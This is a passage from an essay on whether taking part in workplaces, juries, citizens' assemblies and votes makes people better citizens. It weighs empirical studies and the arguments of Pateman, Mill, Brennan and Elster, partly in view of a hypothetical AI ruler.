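Pateman put industry at the centre for three reasons. First, most people spend much of their lives at work, and running a workplace teaches them to manage collective affairs in a way that is hard to match elsewhere. Second, workplaces are themselves political systems, in which some people give orders and others obey, so having a say there is valuable in itself. Third, people need a fair degree of economic equality to take part in politics on equal terms, and she thought abolishing the permanent division between managers and workers would help bring it about.

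For Pateman, political equality means equal power to determine the outcome of a decision. If a bakery supervisor asks everyone about the new shifts, listens kindly and then posts the schedule he had already drawn up, she would not call it democracy, because he has kept all the authority. If the workers can sway him but he has the last word, they have partial participation. Full participation would give each of them equal power over the result. Pateman also separated lower-level decisions, such as how a work group does its job, from higher-level ones, such as where the firm invests.

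By this standard, an AI ruler that consulted citizens and then decided for itself would offer them partial participation at most. But Pateman conceded that, on the evidence she had, fairly minor changes in authority at work might be enough to develop political efficacy, and she expected well-run firms to make such changes for efficiency. If she was right, such a ruler could give people much of the confidence that comes from participation without giving up any real power. She could answer that the result still wouldn't be a democracy, but that wouldn't refute the point about education.

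### The prediction and its rivals

The theory predicts that people who gain a say at work will develop more political efficacy and then become more active in politics. Researchers call it "spillover" when skills or attitudes carry over from one setting to another. Jirjahn and Le (2022), in *Political Spillovers of Workplace Democracy in Germany*, describe three routes besides efficacy. Workers may pick up skills such as public speaking, notice how far their working conditions depend on politics, or develop solidarity with other working people.

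Comparing workers with and without a say can't establish any of this, since confident people may seek both a say at work and a role in politics. Political participation may also lead to influence at work, as when a woman learns to chair meetings in her party and her employer promotes her for it.

A rival theory is that people turn to politics because work treats them badly. In *The Political Consequences of Work*, Selenko, Schilbach and colleagues (2025) call the spillover tradition "can do" and this one "want to do". They screened 16,318 sources from 1998 to 2023, kept the 87 that met their criteria, and found support for both traditions. Workers with more autonomy, more use of their skills and higher incomes took part more in politics, but so did workers whose jobs were insecure. Spillover can't explain why insecure workers took part more, because insecure work gives people a grievance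 but hardly trains them in self-government.

Only 21 per cent of the studies in the review followed people over time. Almost all the evidence linking skills and income to participation was cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person only once. One of the largest studies, which covered more than 14,000 workers in 27 European countries in 2010–11, was also cross-sectional. J. Ryan Lamare, a co-author, told the University of Illinois that people's experience at work heavily influences their civic life, but a single round of answers cannot show this.

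### Following the same people over time

In *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, the Swedish political scientist Per Adman (2008) tested the prediction with a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, and found no effect on political participation. According to *Unemployment, workplace democracy and political participation*, a summary of his doctoral dissertation, interviewers questioned a representative sample of 1,460 people in 1997, and 1,054 of them also answered a postal survey in 1999.

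Adman measured two kinds of influence at work: job autonomy, or how much control people have over their own work, and face-to-face participation, or whether they joined in decisions at meetings, gave presentations, and planned or chaired meetings. Job autonomy made no substantial difference to political activity in any of his analyses. People with more face-to-face participation were more politically active at a single point in time. This association disappeared when he tested whether people with a say at work became more active by 1999 than people without one who had been equally active in 1997.

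Adman concluded that earlier researchers, who relied on cross-sectional data, had probably mistaken self-selection and reverse causation for spillover. This is a strong objection to the earlier work, though his own test could also have missed a real effect. He points out that two years may be too short for one to appear. An effect could also have appeared too early for the test to detect. A woman who had chaired meetings at work for ten years might already have become more active because of it by 1997. The method would then treat that gain as part of her starting point and detect only later gains.

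Adman also did not test participation in company-wide decisions, where he says the theory would predict the strongest effect. Employees rarely take part in such decisions, so researchers have rarely been able to study them. His result is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that meetings and presentations in ordinary jobs make people politically active. It does not cover political knowledge or tolerance, which he lists as a separate part of the theory that few people had examined.

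German works councils come closer to the kind of say Pateman had in mind. The whole workforce elects a council every four years, and the law gives it a veto over some management decisions and an equal part in others, such as how the firm allocates working hours. Councils exist only where employees initiate them, so researchers can compare workers with and without one. Jirjahn and Le used five rounds of a large household survey between 2001 and 2019 to examine which private-sector workers had a strong or very strong interest in politics.

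Overall, 36 per cent of these workers were interested in politics. Those with a council at their workplace were about 2 percentage points more likely to be interested than similar workers without one, and those who sat on a council were almost 9 points more likely. Jirjahn and Le also compared the same people at different times, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as a talkative nature or a political family. The link with works councils remained. A similar link between trade union membership and political interest did not, which suggests that politically minded people had joined unions rather than become interested in politics through them.

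The larger figure for council members fits Mill's view that holding an office teaches more than voting for someone else to hold it. But members choose to stand for election, and some may do so because their interest in politics is already growing. The comparison over time controls for traits that stay the same, but not for growing interest.

The results also differed by sex. Men with a council were almost 5 points more likely to be interested in politics, while Jirjahn and Le found no evidence of a gain for women. They suggest that women's larger share of housework and childcare leaves less room for politics, and that traditional gender roles play a part. This is plausible for Germany, but Adman cites an American study in which participation at work affected women's political activity and not men's. Women's double burden wouldn't explain that result. Greater interest also doesn't necessarily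 lead to action, since a man may follow the news more closely without ever going to a meeting.

### Twenty minutes a week

Experiments address self-selection by letting chance decide who gets a say. Wu and Paluck (2020) report two in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*. The first involved 1,752 sewing workers in 65 groups at a textile factory in China. Most were women, and the factory had given them few chances to speak. According to *From the Factory Production Floor*, an account of the fieldwork, workers in one group lined up in two straight rows at their first meeting without being told to.

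Each group already had a 20-minute meeting every morning, where the supervisor lectured on output and wrote a target for each worker on a whiteboard. In groups chosen at random, Wu and Paluck changed one meeting a week for six weeks. In those meetings, the supervisor kept quiet, a research assistant invited the workers to discuss their work, and each worker announced her own target. In the other groups, an assistant sat in on the usual meeting and took notes.

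Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers answered a survey on a six-point scale. Those who had attended the participatory meetings were less inclined to believe that people should obey authority without question (an average of 3.87, against 4.23 in the other groups) or that people get what they deserve (3.86 against 4.10). They reported more engagement with politics, such as following political news (4.06 against 3.80), and slightly more involvement in family decisions and social life.

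The second experiment involved 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of an American university. Supervisors ran the participatory meetings themselves, after training in how to listen without interrupting. Deference to authority and belief in a just world again fell, but the declines were barely statistically significant. Wu and Paluck did not ask these staff about participation outside work.

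These are the best grounds so far for thinking that having a say at work changes people in some way, but the Chinese results should be treated with caution. The team that ran the meetings also collected the answers, so workers whom an assistant had encouraged for six weeks to say whatever was on their minds may simply have felt freer to criticise authority on her survey. However, the same workers rated their own factory's management higher than the others did, which counts against this explanation because mere frankness would probably have lowered those ratings too. The workers reported their own political engagement, and Wu and Paluck say that later research should check these reports against behaviour. The survey did not measure political efficacy, although the theory depends on it.

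The capacities that changed are also only part of civic capacity. People who defer less may be quicker to suspect a bad ruler, which would matter if a ruling AI began to govern badly. But without knowledge they can just as easily suspect a good ruler, and nobody tested whether the workers' judgment had improved.

The workers in these meetings gained very little power. They could speak, and in the factory they could name a target, but management still ran everything else. By Pateman's standard this was at best partial participation, so the results fit her concession that small changes might be enough. They fit less well with the requirement that people share real power to learn. No group had full power, so we can't tell from the experiments whether it would have taught the workers more.

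### What the people in charge do

Some studies suggest that the response people get matters as much as the chance to speak. In *How suppression in the workplace can affect political participation*, Geurkink, Akkerman and Sluiter analysed the experiences of 3,129 Dutch workers. Those whose supervisors had supported them when they raised a problem participated more in politics. The researchers suggest that workers carry over to politics what they have learned at work about their own ability to make a case (internal political efficacy) and about whether people in authority respond (external political efficacy).

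An American study, *High Involvement Work Systems and Political Efficacy*, followed the introduction of a scheme that gave workers a larger part in organising their work. Workers' political efficacy did not change overall. It rose in one department where the scheme had strong backing and succeeded, and fell in another with poor labour relations and little support from management. The departments may have differed in other ways, so this comparison proves little by itself. But it suggests why an average across many workplaces might be near zero, because workers may learn that speaking up is useless when management ignores a scheme.

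People may also learn from holding actual responsibility. *Empowered for democracy* (2026) reports that employees who supervise others feel more empowered and become more involved in politics. The data come from Britain and mainland Europe, and some of the British data follow the same people over time. The effect is stronger in countries where ordinary employees have little say. This supports spillover, but participatory democrats would hardly welcome this form of it, because it comes from authority over other people, which only some employees can have.

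People with more education also tend to get the jobs that involve meetings and decisions. In *Reinforcing the educational divide at work* (2025), Geurkink, Akkerman and Sluiter argue that unequal access to political learning at work widens the differences in who takes part in politics. The workplace then educates the people who need it least, whereas Pateman hoped it would draw in people left out of politics.

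### If the loop runs backwards

If people learn to participate by participating, they should get worse at it when they do it less. Suppose a town's residents stop deciding how to spend its budget. Fewer of them learn to read a budget, so fewer feel able to object to one, and those who still could object find nobody to join them. The residents then put up less resistance to the next proposal to take a decision away from them, and may even welcome it. When people in that position say they would rather leave government to experts or to a machine, their preference may partly result from having had so little practice.

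If each step in the decline weakens the next only slightly, participation will settle at a lower level rather than disappear. How far it would fall depends on how strongly each step affects the next, and the workplace studies suggest that at least one of these links is weak. If, as Adman found, people who gain a say at work don't become more active in politics, people who lose one shouldn't become much less active either.

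There is some evidence of decline, though most of it concerns people who lost more than a say in decisions. Adman found that unemployed Swedes voted less, contacted officials less, signed fewer petitions and had less confidence in their ability to affect politics, even after he allowed for differences in social and economic position. For voting and contacting officials, lower incomes, fewer ties to organisations and not being asked to take part explained most of the gap, while lack of interest explained little. These findings come from comparing different people, so they share some of the weaknesses he criticised elsewhere. They also suggest that people can drop out of politics before they lose any ability, because they have lost touch with those who would have drawn them in.

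Confidence may spread from person to person in a similar way. In *If they can do it, so can I*, Snoep-Delleman, Akkerman and colleagues (2025) studied 829 Dutch workers and found that those who had seen or heard of supervisors supporting a colleague who spoke up were more confident that they could speak up effectively themselves. If people learn partly by watching others succeed, each person who stops speaking up also leaves others with one less example to learn from.

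Losing a part in government would also be a more direct loss than any these studies examine. The studies test whether what people learn at work carries over to politics. Citizens who stop making political decisions lose practice in the activity they would later need to resume, so the weak results from workplaces can't show that they would keep the ability.

Resuming it would be hard because people become capable by taking part, but those who have never taken part may lack the ability to make a democracy work. Mansbridge reports that Kaufman called this the "paradox of participatory democracy". She adds that when reformers handed power to city neighbourhoods, the new bodies were sometimes so incompetent or corrupt that they put off even the people running them. Later reforms, such as Chicago's school reform from 1988, kept a higher authority to watch over local groups, step in when they failed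 and pass on what worked. New England states similarly require towns to hold a meeting at least once a year, and some train the people who chair it. Beginners can learn this way as long as someone above them already knows how to govern. If a whole people had lost the ability, the only experienced overseer left might be the ruler they wanted to replace.

Grievance can interrupt the decline. Geurkink and colleagues found that workers whose supervisors had silenced or punished them were more likely than others to contact politicians and to protest. A ruler who governs badly may therefore provoke the participation that brings him down, even among people with little practice. But a ruler who governs well gives people few such grievances, so the decline could go furthest under an AI that did its work well, much as Mill expected of a good despot. Some people might still resent having no say, however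 good the results. We can't tell from the workplace studies how many would, because the workers who protested had been treated badly.

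## Do juries, assemblies and votes make people better citizens?

The workplace studies test the educative argument indirectly, by examining whether a say at work carries over into politics. Juries, citizens' assemblies and elections are themselves ways of taking part in government. Researchers who study them face the same difficulty that Adman found in the research on jobs, because the people who take part often differed from everyone else before they started.

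### Who turns up

If residents who attend a town's monthly budget meetings know more about the budget than those who stay at home, the meetings may have taught them. But a retired accountant who already reads the council's minutes is also more likely to attend than a nurse on night shifts who has never seen them.

People who choose to participate may already differ from those who don't, which is known as the selection problem. Researchers can allow for differences they have measured, such as age and schooling, but not for those they haven't, such as growing up with parents who argued about politics. The problem usually makes participation look more educational than it is, but it can also make it look less educational. If people come to meetings because they are angry with the council, they will trust it less than other residents do, even if the meetings have slightly raised their trust.

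Defenders of the argument long doubted that anyone could solve this. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, report that by 1989 Pateman thought the question might never be settled. They also quote Mansbridge, who thought taking part in one forum probably encourages people to take part in another, but admitted that "it has been hard to demonstrate this effect persuasively".

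The best remedy is to let chance decide who takes part, as Wu and Paluck did in their factory experiment. If a city draws the members of an assembly by lot, the people it draws and the people it passes over should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference between them probably comes from the assembly. Experimenters get the same advantage by offering a randomly chosen group a reason to vote.

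Random selection does less to prevent self-selection when people can refuse. If half of those drawn for an assembly decline, the half who attend have still chosen to be there. The safest comparison is between everyone who was drawn, including those who declined, and everyone who was not. But counting people who never attended makes the measured effect smaller, so researchers need many more people to detect it.

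### Jurors whose trials collapsed

American courts come close to running such an experiment without meaning to. Jury service is compulsory, so many people arrive reluctantly, according to an article in The Jury Expert. Once seated, jurors have little control over what happens next. The defendant may plead guilty on the second morning, or the judge may declare a mistrial, and the jurors go home without deciding anything.

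Gastil, Deess and Weiser (2002), in *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room*, used these accidents in a pilot study of 794 people who had sat on criminal juries in one county in Washington State. They matched the jurors' names with official voting records. Jurors who had reached a verdict went on to vote at a rate about 10 percentage points higher than jurors who had served as alternates, whose trials had ended early or who had failed to agree, after allowing for how often each had voted before. (The 2008 article gives the pilot's result as 7.7 per cent, apparently because it takes a standardised coefficient of 0.077 for a difference in turnout.)

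The larger study covered 13,237 jurors in eight counties across seven states. Gastil and colleagues found voting records for about two thirds of them, typically covering the five years before the trial and the five years after. They compared jurors who had deliberated with jurors whose trials had been cancelled before deliberation began. They ran the comparison separately for criminal and civil trials, and for jurors who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections and those who had voted in at least half.

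Of the four groups, only infrequent voters on criminal juries showed a clear effect. Their later turnout was about 4 percentage points higher if they had reached a verdict and about 7 points higher if they had deadlocked on at least one charge. Each additional charge they considered added a little over 1 point. For someone who reached a verdict on a single charge, the increase amounts to one extra vote in about every 25 elections.

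The evidence for the 4-point figure is weaker than the size of the study suggests. It passed only the most lenient test the researchers used, which lets through a chance result up to one time in ten. But they had predicted in advance that the effect would be strongest among infrequent voters, and they found it again in a separate study of jurors in King County, which includes Seattle. Infrequent voters there who had deliberated voted at a rate about 4 points higher than those who had not, again by the lenient test. Regular voters again did not change. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because they are the same size and appear in the group the researchers predicted.

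The difference between criminal and civil juries is less certain. The estimate for infrequent voters on civil juries was also positive, at 2 points, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be equal. Even so, *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller, 2014) also reports that voting records from seven states showed no overall gain in civic engagement after service on a civil jury. Gastil and his co-authors had expected this because civil cases are usually private disputes, often technical ones, and the jurors generally don't have to reach a unanimous verdict.

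### What jurors might be learning

Alternate jurors allow a rough test of Mill's contrast between jurors and the courtroom audience, because they sit through the trial but don't join the deliberation unless another juror drops out. In the eight-county study, serving as an alternate had no detectable effect on voting in any group of voters. That fits Mill, but the study included only 576 alternates. Among infrequent voters who served on criminal trials, the estimated effect for alternates was half that for jurors who reached a verdict, and its margin of error included both zero and the jurors' estimate.

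More surprisingly, jurors on deadlocked juries showed the biggest gain in voting in the larger study, although the pilot had treated a deadlock as a failed experience that should teach little. They had deliberated for nine hours on average, against three and a half for juries that agreed, and 79 per cent of them had asked the judge for help, against 28 per cent. If more charges and longer deliberation both go with more voting, the gain may come from the work of deciding rather than the satisfaction of having reached a verdict.

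Nearly two thirds of the jurors surveyed in the King County study said jury service had been better than they expected. Among infrequent voters, those who had enjoyed it more voted more afterwards. But this did not explain the effect of deliberating, since jurors who had deliberated did not rate their service any higher than those who had not. It is still unclear why deliberating raised turnout. Gastil and colleagues think the jury's real authority matters, and perhaps also its ceremony, such as the robes and everyone rising when the judge comes in.

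If the ceremony of jury service explains why jurors later vote more, that would be awkward for the educative argument. A man who had rarely voted may leave the courthouse feeling that citizens have duties, and vote more for that reason, without any improvement in his judgment. In interviews with 12 jurors, none mentioned voting when asked simply what jury service reminded them of, but nine eventually did when the questions turned to responsibility and civic duty. On this evidence, jury service and voting are linked through a sense of duty, which is part of public spirit. Voting records don't show whether people choose more wisely.

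Democratic Audit's *People who serve on juries are more likely to involve themselves*, from the same research project, reports that former jurors also paid more attention to the news, talked more with friends and neighbours about community issues and had more confidence in government and the courts. These gains would matter more to Mill than turnout does, but they are self-reported, whereas the turnout figures come from official records.

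### A long weekend in Dallas

A minipublic is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study a public question and give a judgment on it. America in One Room, one of the most closely followed, met in Dallas in September 2019. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) tracked the 523 registered voters who attended and 844 others who did not attend but answered much the same questionnaires.

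From Thursday to Sunday, the participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. A committee whose members held differing political views had checked the briefing papers for balance. The participants had no power to decide anything. They filled in a questionnaire before the event and another as they left. The researchers surveyed them again ten months later, shortly before the presidential election of November 2020, and once more after it.

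The participants' opinions changed a good deal over the weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. Republican support for some of the most hard-line immigration proposals shifted by as much as 40 percentage points. Most of the change later faded. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the participants' average position on immigration moved from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend and was back at 4.01 by the following July. Across all five subjects, the remaining movement was no longer distinguishable from that of the people who had stayed at home.

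Other changes lasted. Ten months later, participants were more likely than the comparison group to feel that their political opinions were worth listening to, a standard measure of internal political efficacy, and they followed the election campaign more closely. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That difference was absent at the end of the weekend, so they seem to have learned this on their own afterwards. All these gains were concentrated among people with moderate political views, who had started out less engaged than people nearer the extremes.

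The delayed gain in knowledge is the most interesting of these results for the educative argument because it suggests that the weekend gave people a reason to keep learning, as well as some facts. But the gain was modest and measured by only two factual questions, and knowing facts such as which party holds the Senate doesn't ensure that someone can judge a tax bill well.

Fishkin and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the participants intended to vote, against 86 per cent of the comparison group. But about 5 per cent of each group said that they would not vote or would vote for a minor candidate. The gap arises because more of the comparison group did not know, would not say or skipped the question. So the participants were more decided, or more willing to tell a pollster what they had decided, which is not quite the same as being more likely to vote.

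The researchers also estimated how much of the effect on voting worked through each of the lasting changes. Following the campaign more closely accounted for about 2.5 percentage points of the increase in intention to vote, and greater confidence and knowledge accounted for about 1 point each. When people reported after the election whether they had voted, the effect through campaign attention was only about 1 point, and the effect through confidence disappeared. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both attention and voting. A friend made in Dallas could easily break that assumption by sending articles about the campaign and later offering a lift to the polling station.

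A more basic reason for caution is that the two groups differed at the start. The share of people with no more than a high-school education was 11 percentage points higher in the comparison group, whose members were also more often white, married and homeowners, and somewhat more conservative. The researchers adjusted for these differences, and found that the groups had started with similar general knowledge and attitudes toward people who disagreed with them. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, and people willing to give up a long weekend to talk about politics with strangers may well have been more ready than others to become more engaged.

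The participants in the Dallas weekend did not have to answer for any results. If they really did gain confidence and attention that lasted a year, then discussion without power can develop some civic capacities, as the small changes in the Chinese factory also seemed to. A ruler who decided everything could hold such weekends too, but they might not work as well, because the Dallas participants went home to an election in which they could vote, and so had some use for what they had learned.

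### Lisbon, Australia and Oregon

Lisbon's citizens' assembly allows a cleaner comparison because the city chose the participants at random. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, by Duarte and colleagues, compares participants with other people and with their own earlier answers. Two full days in the assembly raised participants' external political efficacy, their political knowledge and the importance they attached to the issues discussed. It did not raise their trust in political institutions or help them recognise how difficult it is to make policy.

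External efficacy and trust both concern the government, but one can rise without the other, as happened here. A woman who spends two days telling city officials about her bus route may conclude that they listen to people like her and still doubt that the national parliament is honest. The lack of a rise in trust does little to weaken the educative argument, because trust is not one of the civic capacities, and people who trust a government too readily are badly placed to correct it.

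The other missing effect matters more, because Mill expected people who handled public business to start seeing it as those responsible for it do. Two days may be too short for that, particularly if the members discuss proposals that somebody else will have to pay for and carry out.

Knobloch and Gastil (2015), in *Civic (Re)socialisation*, studied how long such changes last and whether people act on them. They asked participants in the 2009 Australian Citizens' Parliament and the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review how they thought they had changed, first right after the event and again a year later. Participants reported more confidence in themselves, in deliberation and, on some measures, in government. They also reported talking more about public affairs and taking part more in their communities, but rarely doing more in institutional politics. Knobloch and Gastil's earlier chapter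 on the Australian case, *Participant Accounts of Political Transformation* (2013), likewise describes profound changes that did not appear to extend to the most institutional kinds of politics.

This evidence is weaker than Lisbon's, since people who have spent several days at a well-run event may feel that it changed them whether or not it did. But the same bias should also have inflated their reports of institutional activity, and those reports showed little increase. A citizen who talks more with her neighbours but still keeps away from parties and officials has gained something of value, though it is less clear that she has gained what she would need to hold a government to account.

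Knobloch and Gastil review earlier studies of other forums, which found mixed results. Participants in deliberative polls, which follow the same model as the Dallas weekend, have consistently gained internal political efficacy. At another kind of large public meeting, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In one American programme of discussion forums, participants became less confident that their group could accomplish anything political. Perhaps they were right, in which case they had learned something true, even though it would count as a loss in a survey of efficacy.

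All of these events were short. A few days in an assembly or a jury room is far less than the regular public work over months or years that Mill had in mind. We can't infer from a small effect after a few days whether longer participation would have a large effect or the same small one. This is hard to test by experiment, because few towns would let a researcher assign council seats by lot.

### Paying people to vote

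Most citizens never sit on a jury or in an assembly, and they take part in government mainly by voting. If a vote gives people a reason to follow public affairs, as Mill thought, people who are made to vote should learn more about politics. Experimenters can test this by paying some people to vote.

Experiments on whether getting people to vote makes them better informed have produced conflicting results. Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks ran a small experiment among college students in Montreal during the 2007 Quebec election. All the students earned money by answering two surveys, but some, chosen at random, also had to vote to be paid. These students hardly differed from the others in how much they knew about politics, followed it or discussed it. But in Victoria Shineman's experiment around a San Francisco city election, published in 2018, people given an incentive to vote became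 better informed as well as more likely to vote.

Both could be right. News about a provincial election is hard to avoid, so students may learn about as much whether or not they vote. A city election gets less coverage, so a voter who wants to make a sensible choice has to look for information. This would mean that people learn more from voting when the election gets less coverage, though neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

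Shineman's result supports one step in Mill's reasoning, that people inform themselves when they have a practical use for the information. It is much weaker evidence of lasting development. A woman who reads about the candidates for sheriff because she is about to vote learns something for that election, but may have forgotten most of it by the next one. If people read because they are going to vote, they would probably stop reading soon after they stopped voting.

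### Referendums and political knowledge

Voting in a referendum is more demanding than voting in an election, because voters decide a question themselves. In about half of the American states, citizens can also put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures, a procedure called the ballot initiative. Some political scientists have argued that initiatives educate people, because the campaigns give voters information and a motive to absorb it. They found that residents of states with many initiatives knew more about politics.

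Nicholas Seabrook, Joshua Dyck and Edward Lascher disputed this in 2015. They thought a long list of measures might just as easily overwhelm voters, and that the measures take time away from learning how representative government works. They used different data, matched voters in initiative states with similar voters elsewhere, and found no relationship between initiatives and general political knowledge.

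Matching is weaker than random assignment, and the western states that use the initiative most differ from other states in many ways. But the lack of random assignment weakens the earlier, more favourable studies at least as much. The dispute is also about *general* knowledge, such as which party controls Congress. A Californian who has voted on a water bond may have learned a good deal about reservoirs that a test of general knowledge would miss. The finding therefore counts against the idea that direct democracy increases people's general political knowledge, but it does not show whether they learn about the questions they decide.

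### Villages that chose their own projects

International donors have tested participation on a larger scale than anyone else, though usually for other reasons. In community-driven development, a donor gives a village money and requires the villagers to decide together how to spend it, often with rules to ensure that women and young people have a say. Donors hope the village will gain a well or a school and also get into the habit of making decisions together.

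*Localizing Development*, a World Bank report on participation, explains that participatory development projects usually bring grants, small loans and training along with the meetings. If villagers cooperate better afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the meetings are the reason or whether it is because the village is richer and has a new building to meet in.

In 2012, Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel published a study of such a programme in Sierra Leone. The 236 villages in the study were randomly assigned to receive it or not. The researchers wrote down their analysis plan in advance so that they could not pick out favourable results later. After about four years, the villages in the programme had better local facilities and somewhat better economic conditions, but the researchers found no lasting change in how villagers made decisions, how far they acted together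 or how much say women and young people had.

The researchers tested how people behaved as well as asking them questions. In one test, they offered every village vouchers for building materials, which the villagers could use only if they raised some money of their own. Villages that had spent years in the programme were no better at raising the money than the others.

This is the most discouraging result for the educative argument because the villagers, unlike the participants in Dallas, controlled a real budget and lived with the results, and did so for years rather than days. A defender of the argument could reply that the villagers were following the donor's rules to get the donor's money, so they learned how to satisfy a donor. She could also reply that existing chiefs and elders kept their authority throughout, and a new committee beside them could not change much. Both replies are plausible,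 and both amount to saying that this was not the right kind of participation. But if she says this after every disappointing result, no result could count against her theory. To avoid that, she has to say beforehand which features make participation educational.

### Brennan's objection

In the disappointing cases described so far, participation made no difference, but the American philosopher Jason Brennan thinks it often does harm. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he sorts citizens into hobbits, who know and care little about politics; hooligans, who follow it as fans follow a football team; and vulcans, the very few who weigh evidence calmly. He argues that participation mostly turns hobbits into hooligans, rather than into something like vulcans, as Mill hoped.

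Brennan relies largely on research into political psychology. People with strong political loyalties accept weak evidence for their own side and look for faults in good evidence for the other. They also tend to dislike opponents just for being opponents. Brennan cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that the people who most often talk with someone they disagree with are less likely to take part in politics, so the most active citizens are often those who hear the other side least. He uses this research as part of a case for epistocracy.

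The selection problem affects Brennan's evidence as well as Mill's. Active citizens may be more partisan because taking part made them so, or because partisans are more eager to take part. Mutz's finding fits the second explanation, since someone with friends in both parties may stay out of politics to avoid offending them. A survey of active citizens therefore cannot show whether politics made them wiser or more foolish.

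Evidence from following the same people through a campaign is harder to dismiss. The participants in Dallas left four days of moderated discussion with less hostility towards the other party, but much of that hostility returned over ten months of a bitter presidential race. Fishkin and colleagues add that campaigns are known to increase this kind of hostility. The rise during the campaign is roughly what Brennan would predict, but he would have expected the discussion to increase hostility too.

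The obvious reply to Brennan is that the form of participation matters. Grillos (2021), in *Participation Improves Collective Decisions (When It Involves Deliberation)*, tested this in a Nairobi laboratory with 570 people, who worked in groups to earn money for a shared fund. Each group was randomly assigned to have the experimenter choose its task, to vote on the task without discussion, or to talk until its members agreed. The groups that talked made better decisions, and their members were more likely to change their preferences, accept the outcome and think it fair. The evidence that they later behaved differently was weaker. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that discussion improves decisions than that it improves the people who take part.

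Another result from Dallas is ambiguous evidence against Brennan. Participants' policy views were a better predictor of how they would vote than the comparison group's were, and Fishkin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had become better at voting for what they wanted. But stronger partisanship could produce the same result, since a hooligan takes both his opinions and his vote from his party. The researchers' reading is more likely to be right here, because the participants had just spent a weekend moving away from their parties' positions.

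If, as this reply implies, juries and moderated assemblies develop people while campaigns make them hostile, then the educative argument supports forms of participation that few people experience and gives little support to elections, in which nearly everybody takes part. Mill would not have been very surprised, because he expected more from juries and local office than from national elections. Assemblies are also hard to scale. At about 500 people an event, reaching a million voters would take 2,000 weekends like the one in Dallas. Online groups would be much cheaper, but the Australians who deliberated only online reported few changes in themselves.

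### The findings side by side

| Activity | Design | What improved | What did not | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries, United States (Gastil and colleagues) | Jurors who deliberated compared with jurors whose trials were cancelled; official voting records | Turnout among infrequent voters, by about 4 points after a verdict and 7 after a deadlock | Turnout among regular voters | Typically five years of later elections |
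| Civil juries, United States (Gastil and colleagues; Hans and colleagues) | The same comparison | Nothing clearly | Turnout | No overall gain to last |
| America in One Room, Dallas (Fishkin and colleagues) | 523 participants and 844 others, not fully alike at the start | Internal efficacy, attention to the campaign, basic knowledge | Changes in policy views and lower hostility, which mostly faded | Ten months to just over a year |
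| Citizens' assembly, Lisbon (Duarte and colleagues) | Random selection of participants | External efficacy, knowledge, importance given to the issues | Trust in institutions; grasp of how hard policymaking is | Gains followed two full days of meetings |
| Assemblies in Australia and Oregon (Knobloch and Gastil) | Participants' own reports of change | Confidence, discussion, community activity | Institutional political activity, with rare exceptions | Surveys up to a year later |
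| Voting for pay, Montreal and San Francisco (Loewen and colleagues; Shineman) | Random assignment of a reward for voting | Knowledge, in San Francisco only | Knowledge and engagement, in Montreal | Measured around a single election |
| Ballot initiatives, United States (Seabrook and colleagues) | Matched voters in states with and without them | Nothing detectable | General political knowledge | Compares states, not people over time |
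| Village development, Sierra Leone (Casey and colleagues) | Random choice among 236 villages | Local facilities and economic conditions | Collective action; the say of women and young people | Measured after about four years |
| Group decisions, Nairobi (Grillos) | Random assignment to discussion, voting or no choice | Quality of decisions, agreement, sense of fairness | Behaviour, where the evidence was weaker | Measured in the laboratory |

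## Can participation be justified by its effects on those who take part?

The donors in Sierra Leone had villagers meet and make decisions together partly because they hoped it would change the villagers. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argues that politics cannot have such benefits as its main purpose. He accepts that taking part can benefit people, but thinks it does so only when they are trying to achieve something else.

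### The chess player and the Chartists

Some benefits come only to people who are aiming at something else. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, keeps a person awake. Elster calls such benefits by-products. He thinks the benefits of political participation are "essentially by-products" and would disappear if people made them the main purpose. He is criticizing participatory democrats from Mill to Pateman, who on his reading make educating the participants the goal of politics.

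Elster compares politics to chess. A player can enjoy an elegant game, but only while he is trying to win. If he says he plays for elegance alone, he is deceiving himself, because Elster thinks there is no elegant way of losing. That is a little too strong, since people do admire brilliant sacrifices that fail, but they wouldn't admire them if the player hadn't been trying to win.

Elster's political example is the Chartists, who campaigned in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s for a People's Charter that would have given all men the vote. In 1980 someone asked the historian E. P. Thompson whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact. Thompson replied that this wasn't really the point. The rally gave people self-respect, he said, just as Chartism had been "terribly good for the Chartists" although they never got the Charter. Elster answers that no Chartist would have talked like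 that, and that they gained self-respect because they thought they might get the Charter and fought for it in earnest.

The Chartists lost but still gained something, so on Elster's account people can benefit from taking part without succeeding. They do need to care about their goal and believe they might reach it. This fits the finding that American jurors who had rarely voted before voted more after serving on a deadlocked jury.

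The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Taking part benefits people only if they are seriously pursuing some other goal, such as a fair law.
2. People who take part mainly for the benefits are not seriously pursuing another goal.
3. The reason a society gives in public for having an institution becomes people's own reason for taking part in it.
4. So a society that justifies participation mainly by these benefits will lose them.

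Elster does not spell out premise 3, but he needs it to get from the motives of individuals to the justification of institutions. It is also the easiest premise to doubt.

### Praise afterwards, reasons beforehand

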